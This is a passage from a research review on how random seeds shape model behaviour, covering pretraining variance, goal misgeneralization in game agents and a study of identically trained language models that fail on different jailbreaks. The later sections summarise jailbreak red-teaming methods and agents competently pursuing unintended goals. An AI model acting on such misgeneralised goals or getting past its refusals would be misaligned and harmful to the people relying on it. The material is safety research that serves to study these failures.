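| ImageNet classifier, ordinary test | 0.034 |
| ImageNet classifier, newly collected photographs | 0.071 |
| ImageNet classifier, objects in unusual settings | 0.179 |
| ImageNet classifier, sketches | 0.257 |
| BERT-base, paraphrase test | 0.21 |
| BERT-large, paraphrase test | 2.08 |

Jordan names two exceptions to his finding that all seeds perform about equally well. The first is unstable fine-tuning. BERT-large had ten times the real spread of BERT-base, and its accuracy could vary by more than 15 points from run to run. The second is data that differs from the training data. The ImageNet runs had more than seven times as much real spread on sketches as on ordinary photographs. Jordan says the reason is unknown.

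Jordan's method can also estimate how much of the spread in the earlier studies could come from independent errors. Two of McCoy and colleagues' models disagreed on about 7 percent of MNLI examples. If their errors were independent, that disagreement could spread the scores of 100 models over almost one percentage point, which is most of the 1.2 points observed. Independent errors cannot explain the HANS result. Even on a test of only 100 sentences, they would give a standard deviation of at most 5 points, far too little for scores to range from 0 to 66. The spread on pixelated photographs also mostly reflects real differences between models, since independent errors on a test of 50,000 images cannot produce a standard deviation above about 0.2 points.

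Equally accurate models can still give different answers. After long training, two of Jordan's CIFAR-10 networks with different seeds disagreed on about one test image in twenty, roughly as often as each made a mistake. This hardly matters for most uses of an image classifier, because one model's mistakes are as harmful as another's, but it matters more when most of the risk comes from a few particular decisions.

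### Fifty pretraining runs

BERT fills in gaps in text, whereas current assistants are built on decoder language models, which predict the next token. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) made the largest public collection of repeated training runs of such models. It contains ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Every run lasted 143,000 steps on the same English documents, but the seed changed the initial weights and how the documents were mixed into batches.

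The researchers concluded that language-model pretraining is largely stable. At a given size, the runs improved at about the same time and finished with similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests. They agreed much less on individual answers. The researchers compared answers using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where p_o is how often two models give the same answer and p_e is how often they would do so by chance. Kappa settled at about 0.5 early in training and stayed there. If each question has four options and the models choose each option equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means they give the same answer 62.5 percent of the time. Models this small do not know many of the answers, so some of the disagreement is probably guessing.

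Two runs, both at the largest size, were the only ones with loss spikes and the only ones whose final accuracy was clearly unusual for their size. This is direct evidence that optimization failures can cause differences between finished models, and preventing the spikes might have made those two runs more like the rest. But the models from the other runs also agreed only moderately in their answers, even though their loss curves were smooth.

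To look for warning signs in the weights, Van der Wal and colleagues fitted a statistical model that sorts a run's checkpoints into five stages, based on measurements such as the overall size of the weights. Normal runs passed through the stages in order. The two unusual runs left one stage too early and later fell back to a previous one, and they had begun to deviate well before their test scores dropped. Stages learned from models with as few as 31 million weights also identified the bad runs among models with 410 million. However, the method needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final performance reliably, which is too late to save much computing time.

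Scores on gender-bias tests varied a lot between these runs. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute this variation to poor tests, with too few or badly written questions, but D'Amour and colleagues saw such variation in their own study as a real difference between models. Both groups could be right about their own measurements. In D'Amour's study, models from the same pretraining run resembled one another, which would be unlikely if the scores were only noise.

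### When language models converge and diverge

A multiple-choice test records only a model's top answer. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, instead compared the full set of probabilities that two models give to the next token. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{s} p(s) \log \frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

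where p(s) and q(s) are the probabilities that the two models give to token s. The divergence is zero if the models agree exactly, and it grows as they move apart.

Suppose a text reads "The capital of Australia is", and two models both give "Canberra" a probability of 0.5. The first gives "Sydney" 0.4 and "Melbourne" 0.1, while the second gives "Sydney" 0.1 and "Melbourne" 0.4. Both have the same loss on this token, because the loss depends only on the probability of the correct answer. But the KL divergence between them is 0.4 log 4 + 0.1 log ¼, or about 0.42 nats, because they favor different wrong answers.

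Fehlauer and colleagues averaged this measure over pairs of PolyPythias models and 4,662 tokens of text. They found four phases:

1. Until about step 16, the models give every token nearly the same probability, so they differ little and their divergence hardly changes.
2. From about step 16 to 256, they quickly become more alike as they all learn how common each token is.
3. From about step 256 to 2,000, they quickly move apart as they begin to use context, each in its own way.
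4. After about step 2,000, they slowly become more alike again, if they are large enough.

The third phase is surprising because the loss falls throughout it. Each model gets better at predicting text while becoming less like the others.

In the fourth phase, the larger models converged again, and the larger they were, the faster they converged. The smallest models hardly converged at all and finished about as far apart as they had started. This difference appeared even though the five runs at 410 million weights included one of the two unusual ones, which probably made the largest models look less alike.

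The cause of the fourth phase is uncertain. It begins at about the same time that induction heads form. These are parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that these heads may stabilize training, but they caution that learning-rate warmup, which also ends at around step 2,000 in these runs, may have affected the pattern. Separating the two explanations would require repeating the runs with different warmup lengths.

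Convergence was also uneven across words. The models came to agree closely on common tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of". They agreed much less on content words such as nouns, adjectives and verbs. On rare tokens, they ended further apart than before training. This may help explain why agreement on multiple-choice answers stayed flat in *PolyPythias* while the larger models' predictions of ordinary text grew closer. Common words make up much of ordinary text, but the answer to a test question usually depends on a content word.

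### Do larger models differ less?

The largest model in these two studies has 410 million weights, and the largest open models have more than a trillion. Any conclusion about current systems therefore requires extrapolating a trend to models more than 2,000 times larger.

Other work supports the idea that size makes some skills more reliable. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the PolyPythias models on simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue the sequence, depending on the seed. At 160 million and 410 million weights, all ten runs learned to do so, though at different points in training.

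Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) report the same pattern in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They took two language models, replaced some of the final layers with random weights, and retrained each model 80 times on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. Runs of the model with 0.5 billion weights split into two groups, one that learned to answer in the required format and one that scored near zero. Every run of the model with 1.5 billion weights learned the format from the same data. Retraining from new final layers takes less compute than repeating all of pretraining, but it may understate how much fully independent runs differ.

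Theory also gives a reason to expect convergence. Models that predicted the training text perfectly would all give the same probabilities, at least for the kinds of text in the training data, so better models should agree more on familiar text. This argument does not extend to unfamiliar situations, where the training data is consistent with several answers and where McCoy, D'Amour and Jordan all found the largest differences.

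Larger models do not always vary less between seeds. BERT-large varied more than BERT-base when fine-tuned. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained several hundred image generators and scored each on how closely the statistics of its pictures matched those of real photographs. For one recipe repeated with 25 seeds, retraining changed the score 3.2 times as much as generating new pictures from the same model. The spread between seeds stayed at roughly 1 to 2 percent of the average score across four model sizes, and longer training barely reduced it.

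The few studies that repeat the pretraining of larger language models give mixed results. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports eight runs of a model with 1.3 billion weights. Accuracy varied greatly on several benchmarks, even when only the initial weights changed, but accuracy on one common-sense test and the prediction of ordinary text were both fairly steady. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of one recipe had average benchmark scores between 54.0 and 54.5 percent, while their scores on a grammar test differed by 1.6 points. Averaging over many tests can hide how much individual results vary between runs.

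Experiments with averaging models also suggest that separate runs learn different things even when their losses are similar. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models with 300 million weights on a deliberately small, fixed amount of text, then averaged the predictions of models that differed only in their seeds. Three models averaged together had a lower loss than the researchers' estimate for a single model of unlimited size. Averaging would not help if all three made the same predictions. Runs may differ less, though, when each model sees far more text.

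Models can also behave alike but work differently inside. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examined how ten versions of the smallest Pythia model use context to work out the intended meaning of an ambiguous word. The versions improved at this in much the same way during training, but the attention heads that mattered most were in different layers. A researcher who finds a mechanism in one run may therefore have to search for it again in another.

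Much larger models trained with the same recipe will therefore most likely write similar ordinary text and have the same basic skills. We can't infer that they will also share the same values, because neither the pretrained models nor the narrow classifiers in these studies had gone through post-training, which largely determines behaviour such as which requests a model refuses.

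## Can the random seed change which goal an agent pursues?

Small game-playing agents are useful for studying whether goals depend on the seed, because researchers can train hundreds of them with little compute and observe what each one pursues. Developers train these agents by reinforcement learning. The agent acts in a simulated environment and receives a numerical reward when it does well, and the training algorithm adjusts its weights to make rewarded actions more likely.

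Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent in an unfamiliar environment competently pursues a goal that fitted its training but was not the one intended. An agent that stops doing anything sensible has failed in a different way. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain in *Goal Misgeneralization* that this competent pursuit of the wrong goal can happen even if every reward in training is correct, because training may still leave the goal underspecified. Inductive biases and chance then determine which goal the agent learns.

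### A coin at the end of every level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the problem with a video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so getting the coin and going right earned the same reward. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

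The agent's success rate alone would not have revealed this. When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, their agent got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of test levels. That was only slightly better than a crude program that just moved and jumped to the right, which got it in 55.50 percent because the coin is often on the way. They think the trained agent did better only because it was good at avoiding hazards. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

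Langosco and colleagues also varied the share of training levels in which the coin was placed at random. When the share was 2 percent, the agent missed the coin and ran to the end far less often, and larger shares reduced these failures further. A commenter on an earlier account of the work, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), read the published chart as showing that 2 percent cut these failures to a third. He also noticed that the agent died or got stuck more often as the share rose. The coin may not have to appear everywhere during training, since recordings on the page *coinrun videos* show an agent that learned to seek the coin anywhere after training with it only in the rightmost fifth of each level.

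Other tasks need more of these levels. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was usually in the top-left corner of a maze. The mouse still headed for the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10 percent of training levels. When the misleading cue was a dish that usually held the cheese, it was enough for the cheese to be outside the dish in about 1 percent of levels.

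They also proved why rare exceptions may not help. Suppose the most an agent can earn in a level is 1, and the two goals conflict in a share α of training levels. An agent that pursues the wrong goal loses nothing in the other levels, so

$$V_{\text{best}} - V_{\text{wrong goal}} \le \alpha$$

where V is the average reward in training. If α is 0.01, ignoring the cheese costs at most 1 percent of the possible reward, and training that stops within 1 percent of the best score may never correct the mistake. The theorem shows only that the wrong goal can survive, and not that an agent will learn it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues had more success with methods that keep returning to the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. With these methods the mouse learned to seek the cheese when only 1 percent of levels had it away from the corner.

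In CoinRun, the seed doesn't seem to have mattered much. Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour was consistent across several seeds. Training reliably produced the wrong goal, "go right", which suggests that this was much easier to learn than the intended goal, "get the coin".

### A yellow line or a yellow gem

The result of another of their experiments could have depended more on chance. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, apparently following colour rather than shape.

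Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this choice in more than 1,000 agents. They first found that the original test was flawed because the game shrinks each image before the agent receives it, which erased the line about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze where both objects stayed visible, which also cut the training time for one agent from about 40 hours to 40 minutes on a graphics chip.

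The researchers then trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line. Only the seed differed, and it determined both the agent's initial weights and the mazes it trained in. Each agent was tested in the same 1,000 new mazes, each containing two objects. The researchers recorded which object the agent reached first and measured its skill by the average number of steps it took. A trained agent needed about 4 steps to reach an object, while an agent moving at random needed 96. Agents stepped on an invisible object about 20 percent of the time on their way to the line, so the researchers counted choosing an object 80 percent of the time as a full preference for it.

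When agents trained with the same recipe could choose between a red line and a yellow gem, most strongly preferred the gem, although several equally skilled agents had no preference. But when the line was green, many agents preferred the line and others preferred the gem, and most of them remained skilled at navigating the maze.

The explanation lies in how computers store colour. Each pixel has three numbers, or channels, for red, green and blue, and pure yellow is full red plus full green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both, and its reward is the same. On a black background, the objects appear in the two channels as follows:

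| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | line | line |
| Red line | line | nothing |
| Green line | nothing | line |
| Yellow gem | gem | gem |

Suppose one agent relies only on the red channel and another only on the green, and each must choose between a green line and a yellow gem. The green-channel agent chooses the line, which looks to it exactly like the one it trained on, while the red-channel agent chooses the gem because it can't see the line. If the line is red instead, their choices are reversed. An apparent preference for shape or colour may just reflect which channel the agent happened to use.

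The first 100 agents had trained on textured backgrounds, whose colours were not spread evenly over the three colour channels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that this was why the red and green lines gave different results. They trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, and the results for the two lines were much more alike. When these agents chose between a red line and a green line, they split roughly evenly, though many had no strong preference.

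If the channel explains both choices, agents that prefer the green line to the red line should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. The researchers tested this by fitting a straight line to the two preferences across the 100 agents. The quality of such a fit is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where y_i is how often agent i chose the gem over the red line, ŷ_i is the value the fitted line predicts from its choice between the red and green lines, and ȳ is the average over all agents. The result was 0.56, so the first preference accounts for 56 percent of the variation in the second. Chance in the tests cannot account for much of the rest, because with 1,000 mazes per agent the standard error of a preference is at most 1.6 percentage points.

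Some agents clearly did not fit the explanation. Agent-8894 (the researchers named agents after their seeds) preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well as colour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents on a red line against a black background. They expected these agents to behave alike, because the line is visible in only one channel. But when the agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, they split roughly evenly, and the researchers do not know why. The choice of channel is therefore probably a large part of the cause, but not all of it.

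### One agent in 512

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels and so allows more ways to learn the task. They tested every agent on 11 pairs of objects and searched the results for unusual behaviour.

Agent-439 was the only one of the 512 agents that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly skilled. This is consistent with relying on the blue channel alone, since pure yellow contains no blue. Two other agents did not prefer the white line they had trained on to a yellow one, which suggests that they ignored blue. Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue, although it strongly preferred purple lines.

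Agent-439's preference across 1,000 mazes was too strong to be a fluke of the test, so the agent really was different. The rate of "1 in 500" is much less certain. The researchers searched 22 measurements for each agent, and combinations of them, and a search that wide will usually find something that only one agent does. A single case is also weak evidence of how often the same oddity would appear in another 512 runs.

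### Later studies of agents' goals

More recent experiments suggest that the seed can also affect when an agent's goal changes. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained agents in a simpler version of the cheese maze, with 14 or 15 seeds for each of 12 settings. The cheese was in a random place in 40 to 70 percent of levels. Many agents first learned to head for the corner, collecting the cheese only if it was on the way, and later switched quite suddenly to seeking the cheese. The time of the switch varied between runs. In one setting, only some runs went through the corner-seeking stage. A developer who stopped every run at the same step could therefore get agents with different goals, even if longer training would have led them all to the same goal.

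Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 maze agents to reach objects of various shapes and colours, some with one goal and others with two in succession. The agents chose fairly consistently between objects they had never seen together. A ranking of the objects, fitted separately to each agent's choices, correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90 percent of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues found. Agents trained on two goals often kept preferences from the first stage, and swapping the order of two similar goals could change the final preferences considerably.

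Each of these agents had a different training history or set of distracting objects and was trained with only one seed, so the study cannot measure the seed's effect directly. But Brown and Young built a simple model that predicts an agent's choices from its training history alone, and it also worked on histories it had not been fitted to. This is a hint that the seed mattered less than the history, because otherwise the predictions would have been poor.

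The main results of Abdel Sadek and colleagues cannot settle the question either, because they are averaged over seeds and so do not show whether some mice always sought the cheese while others never did. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) does report a split between runs, but in performance rather than in goals. On a simulated gene-therapy task, 50 runs of one method divided into a cluster with low scores and a group spread over a wide range of higher scores.

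### Would this happen in larger systems?

The maze results show that the seed can change what a competent agent pursues, but there are reasons not to apply them directly to advanced AI. Ramanauskas and Şimşek say that their maze may be too simple for agents to learn any meaningful generalization. Following a colour channel is also a very minimal goal. An agent that goes to the gem because it cannot see the red line differs from the others in what it can see, and may not differ in anything we would call a value.

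The researchers also built the ambiguity into the task. Nothing in training favoured the red channel over the green, so chance unsurprisingly decided between them. Real training data is far more varied and may resolve many such ambiguities, as a few levels with randomly placed coins did in CoinRun. But the developers could add those levels only because they knew which two goals to separate.

Goal misgeneralization also occurs outside toy environments. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, ten worked examples of sums with two unknown values, each of which the model had to ask the user for. When they gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. This example comes from a single trained model, so it doesn't show whether a model trained with another seed would have made the same mistake.

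The maze results are worrying because ordinary performance measures would not have exposed the differences between agents. A red-channel agent and a green-channel agent can reach a yellow line equally fast and earn the same reward, so a developer would have no reason to prefer either until a red or green line appeared. The BERT models tested on HANS had the same problem, so it is not limited to mazes or reinforcement learning.

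The coin and maze experiments suggest that the seed matters most when training makes two goals about equally easy to learn. In the coin experiment, "go right" was apparently much easier to learn than "get the coin", and agents learned the same goal across seeds. In the maze experiment, where the red and green channels were about equally useful on a black background, different seeds led to different goals. Whether a language model's seed can change its values may therefore depend on how often its training makes two values about equally easy to learn.

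## How much does a language model's safety behaviour depend on its particular training run?

If a developer pretrains two language models separately on the same data and gives both the same safety training, the models will probably fail at fairly similar rates, but often on different requests. This is the main finding of Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They appear to be the first to repeat whole pretraining runs and then teach every resulting model to refuse harmful requests.

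### Repeating both stages of training

Chang and colleagues started from DataDecide, a public collection of models with 1 billion weights each. Its developers pretrained three models on each of 25 datasets, which differ in their sources, filtering and mixing. The three runs on each dataset used different seeds, which determined both the initial weights and the order of the data. Each run covered 100 billion tokens.

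The researchers then post-trained each of these 75 base models twice, producing 150 models. They first used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example conversations, here including safety examples. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. The post-training seed changed only the order of the examples.

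To test the models, the researchers collected 3,212 harmful requests from public sources. Each came with a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get around a model's refusals. Every model answered every prompt 20 times, and the researchers used WildGuard, an automatic judge, to identify refusals. A model's failure rate on a prompt is the share of its 20 answers that were not refusals.

Measuring a model's safety behaviour takes several answers per prompt, because a model picks its words partly at random. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) put the same requests to the same models five times. At a temperature of 1, where a model draws each token from its own unaltered probabilities, 12 to 24 percent of prompts were refused on some attempts but not others. At a temperature of 0, where a model always takes the most likely token, 5 to 12 percent still gave mixed results, probably because of tiny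 variations in the chips' arithmetic and mistakes in classifying the responses. A comparison of two models has to separate this noise from real differences between them.

### How to tell whether two models fail on the same requests

Chang and colleagues compared models using the Pearson correlation of their failure rates:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(b_i - \bar{b})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2 \, \sum_i (b_i - \bar{b})^2}}$$

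where a_i and b_i are the two models' failure rates on prompt i, and ā and b̄ are their averages over all prompts.

Suppose a model fails on four prompts 80, 60, 40 and 20 percent of the time. If a second model fails half as often on each prompt, the correlation between their failure rates is 1, although the second model is much safer. A third model with failure rates of 60, 20, 80 and 40 percent is as unsafe on average as the first, but the correlation between those two is zero. The correlation therefore shows whether two models have the same weak points, not how often they fail overall.

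Noise lowers the correlation. If a model really fails on a prompt half the time, an estimate from 20 answers has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. The researchers corrected for this by splitting each model's answers into two halves and measuring the correlation h between them. From h they estimated the reliability ρ of the full set of 20 answers, and used it to adjust the correlation between models:

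$$\rho = \frac{2h}{1+h}, \qquad r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a \, \rho_b}}$$

If h is 0.90 for both models, their reliability is about 0.95, and an observed correlation of 0.80 becomes 0.84.

### Which requests a model fails on

The table shows the average corrected correlation for three kinds of model pair. It also shows how often a reliable failure in one model is a reliable failure in the other. A reliable failure is a prompt on which a model fails at least nine times in ten.

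| What the two models have in common | Corrected correlation | Reliable failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset and pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Dataset only | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Reshuffling the post-training examples hardly changed a model's weak points. A new pretraining run changed them considerably, and changing the data as well made little further difference. These effects ranked in the same order for all 25 datasets. As a rough measure, the squared correlations imply that one model's failure rates account for about 97 percent of the variation in another's if they share a base model, 66 percent if they share only the dataset, and 61 percent if they share neither.

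Even models trained on different data have a lot in common, since nearly all of them refuse the bluntest requests and comply with prompts that use the most effective jailbreaks. Using 1,212 prompts built from 300 requests and 91 jailbreaks, Chang and colleagues estimated how hard each request was for each model to refuse and how well each jailbreak worked on it. They then removed these effects and compared what was left. The gap in correlation between pairs of models that share a base model and pairs that share only a dataset grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Pretraining runs thus differ largely in which combinations of request and jailbreak succeed.

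This pattern was distinctive enough to identify the run. The researchers took one model from each of the 75 runs as a reference, then tried to match the other model from each run to its reference using only failure rates. They succeeded every time, and 98 percent of the time with only 50 randomly chosen prompts. Identifying the dataset was harder, and they did so for 24 of 50 models whose pretraining run was not among the references.

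The differences between runs are smaller on the prompts where a model fails most. On the tenth of prompts where one model failed most often, a model from another run on the same data failed 93 percent as often. Most of what a tester learns about one model's worst weaknesses would therefore apply to the other, though not on every prompt.

Models pretrained with the same seed were only slightly more alike than models pretrained with different seeds, so fixing the seed would not have removed the differences between them.

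### How often a model fails

The data mattered much more for the overall failure rate. Chang and colleagues averaged each model's failures over all prompts and divided the variance between models into three parts:

| Source of variation | Share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining dataset | 49% | 12–70% |
| Pretraining run within a dataset | 32% | 16–59% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11–37% |

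The intervals are wide and overlap, so the ranking of the three is uncertain. Still, the dataset may have had the largest influence on how often a model failed, even though the correlations show that it had little influence on which prompts the model failed on.

Both findings can be true because the correlation ignores a model's overall level of failure. Some datasets may make a model more compliant with nearly every prompt, which raises its average failure rate without changing which prompts it fails on most. The post-training seed seems to have a smaller effect of this kind. Two models with the same base model had almost identical weak points, but one could be somewhat more likely to answer overall.

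A developer can hope to lower the average failure rate by choosing better data, but cannot use the data to decide which failures remain. Measuring even the average well takes several models per dataset, because comparisons using only one model for each often ranked two datasets in the wrong order.

### How far the result applies

The automatic judge classed 52.8 percent of answers as failures to refuse, but Chang and colleagues put the true figure at about 27.8 percent after checking a sample of its decisions. The judge's errors could make two models look more alike than they are, because models that share a base model often write nearly the same answer, and the judge would then make the same mistake on both.

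To check this, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand, without knowing which model had written which. By their labels, the correlation was 0.156 higher for pairs that shared a base model than for pairs that shared only a dataset. The judge's labels for the same answers gave a difference of 0.203. The judge may exaggerate the gap, but it probably did not create it. The human estimate is imprecise, however, with an interval from 0.036 to 0.294. Neither set of labels measures harm directly, because a model can fail to refuse and still give a useless answer.

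Model size is a larger limitation, because the best current models have far more than 1 billion weights. On the one dataset tested at several sizes, the gap was 0.204 at 150 million weights, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. The gap shows no sign of disappearing, but three small sizes cannot establish a trend. Repeating the study with larger models would take a lot of computing. Chang and colleagues cite another team's ten runs at 7 billion weights, which each took about 15,000 GPU-hours on A100 chips.

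All the models also went through versions of one published post-training method, Tülu 3. Replacing its safety examples with others from public collections barely changed the gap, which was 0.178 instead of 0.175 for the same base models. However, the researchers left out reinforcement learning, and commercial developers may train their models much more thoroughly to refuse. That could leave fewer failures, and nobody has measured whether the remaining failures would also differ from run to run.

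### Hidden differences between base models

Testing base models partway through the same safety training may not show a developer early on that they respond to it differently. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) reports a case in which such tests did not work.

One experiment started with copies of a model with 1 billion weights that had trained on 49 billion tokens. Each copy then trained on another 500 million tokens of a different kind of text. One copy got ordinary web pages. Another got safety text, made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies and criticism of those replies. These two copies then received the same supervised fine-tuning, after which they refused harmful requests about equally often and scored within about a point of each other on tests of ability and instruction-following.

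The two copies' refusal rates diverged during DPO, which rewarded helpful answers and had nothing to do with safety. The web copy's rate fell by 32.2 percentage points and the safety copy's by 24.0. These averages varied little across three post-training seeds, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.1 points. Reinforcement learning on arithmetic problems had a similar side effect, lowering the web copy's refusal rate by 16.9 points and the safety copy's by 6.1.

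The experiment shows that two models can pass the same safety tests and still react differently to further training. It does not show that a new seed would produce a hidden difference of this kind, because the copies differed in their data, not their seed.

The order of the data mattered too. Lu and colleagues gave two more copies the same safety text and the same filtered web text, but in opposite orders. Averaged over three tests, DPO lowered refusal by about 21 points when the safety text came last and about 36 when it came first. This is direct evidence of path dependence, because the two models had seen the same material by the end of pretraining.

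The effect weakened when the extra text was a smaller share of all the training. On a slightly different set of prompts, the safety copy's advantage was 9.1 points when the extra text came after 49 billion tokens, 3.0 points after 504 billion, and about 0.5 points after 4 trillion. A brief final stage probably has little effect after a very long pretraining run. The safety copy also refused harmless requests more often.

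### Fine-tuning a finished model

Companies often fine-tune an existing model for their own purposes, and chance can affect the model's behaviour during this training too. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured the size of this effect in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned two open models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on two general question-and-answer datasets from which others had removed anything related to safety. They trained each combination of model and dataset with five random seeds, then measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that each resulting model fulfilled.

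Fine-tuning made the models less safe in every combination, but how much less depended on the seed. The widest gap between seeds was in the smaller model, where one version fulfilled 73 percent of the requests and another fulfilled 82 percent, a difference of about 40 requests. Randomness in the answers caused some of this gap, but on a test of this size it would typically spread five scores over no more than about 5 points.

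Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned the 1-billion-weight model on its own answers to the same questions. This did far less damage, which suggests that the unfamiliar content or style of the human-written answers caused the damage, rather than fine-tuning itself. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's online service, its score improved, which they suspect is because OpenAI adds its own safeguards. The direction of the change can therefore be consistent within one training procedure but reverse in another.

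A smaller comparison in *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a paper on training models to refuse more selectively, suggests that some safety metrics vary less between training runs than others. Between two seeds, the rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests differed by at most 2.3 percentage points, while the refusal rate for harmless requests on one test differed by up to 8.0 points.

In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, Han (2026) fine-tuned a larger model, with 27 billion weights, on 519 examples to make its Korean answers shorter and plainer. Han then tested it on 8,139 questions about social groups that did not contain enough information to answer. The correct response was always "unknown", and wrong responses included choosing the person who fitted a stereotype.

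The share of stereotyped answers rose by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 percentage points in three training runs with different seeds, so the largest increase was 2.2 times the smallest. Testing the same model twice changed its score by only 0.013 points, so the differences between runs came almost entirely from training. Because the questions were limited in variety, only the largest increase was clearly distinguishable from zero. Even if training had no real effect, all three scores would move in the same direction one time in four.

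Han's control group is stronger evidence that the direction of the effect is real. Its three models were trained on the same prompts with the original, longer answers, and their stereotyped answers fell by 1.17 to 1.30 points. Every short-answer model ended up giving more stereotyped answers than every long-answer model.

But the seed can even change the direction of an effect. Han also tried training on short answers that kept their expressions of doubt and clarifying questions. The share of questions that the model answered, instead of saying "unknown", changed by −0.64 points with one seed, +1.71 with another and −2.52 with the last. A developer who had trained only one of these models could have concluded that this kind of training makes a model more cautious or less cautious, depending on the seed.

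Behaviour that the training examples display directly seems much more repeatable than such side effects. In Han's short-answer models, typical answer length fell from at least 1,329 characters to between 74 and 152 with every seed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found an even clearer contrast when they taught models to reason in Greek. They trained one version with three seeds, which reached 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 percent accuracy. The weakest run also left out the required answer line 41 percent of the time, against 10 and 3 percent for the others. Yet all three reasoned in Greek to the same degree, whereas the original models had not reasoned in Greek once in 1,000 attempts.

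This may explain part of what Chang and colleagues found. Refusing a plainly worded harmful request is close to what the safety examples teach, and nearly all their models learned to do it. The runs differed in their responses to unusual jailbreaks, which depend on how a model generalises from those examples.

### Biases and stated values

Safety training aims mainly at refusals, but a model's biases and opinions are closer to what people mean by its values. Some biases already differ between pretraining runs. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the ten PolyPythias models with 410 million weights on pairs of sentences, one expressing a stereotype and the other its opposite. The score is how often a model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence.

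The overall score on one test varied by only 3.94 percentage points between the ten runs, but the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.44 points. The larger figure is weaker evidence than it looks because the physical-appearance category has only 72 sentence pairs, so 19.44 points is a difference of 14 pairs. If each pair were scored by a coin toss, the scores from ten runs would typically span about 18 points. Real models are more consistent than that, but noise in the test could still explain a good part of the range.

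Yahia and colleagues also found that the least biased seed on one test was not the least biased on another, and that the seeds' bias rankings changed during training. Training several models and keeping the one with the best score would therefore be an unreliable way to reduce bias. In the other models they studied, which had gone through every stage of training, overall bias appeared early in pretraining and changed little in post-training.

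Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, reached a similar conclusion about 32 cognitive biases. One example is the framing effect, where a model prefers a treatment with a 90 percent survival rate to one with a 10 percent death rate. They fine-tuned two base models, with 7 billion and 11 billion weights, on each of two sets of instructions, with three seeds each. Some biases were close to zero with one seed and much stronger with another. But the models' overall patterns of bias were more alike when they shared a base model than when they shared a set of instructions.

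This agrees with the finding that jailbreak failures follow the base model. However, Itzhak and colleagues used two base models that differed in both architecture and training data, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of a particular pretraining run from that of the recipe.

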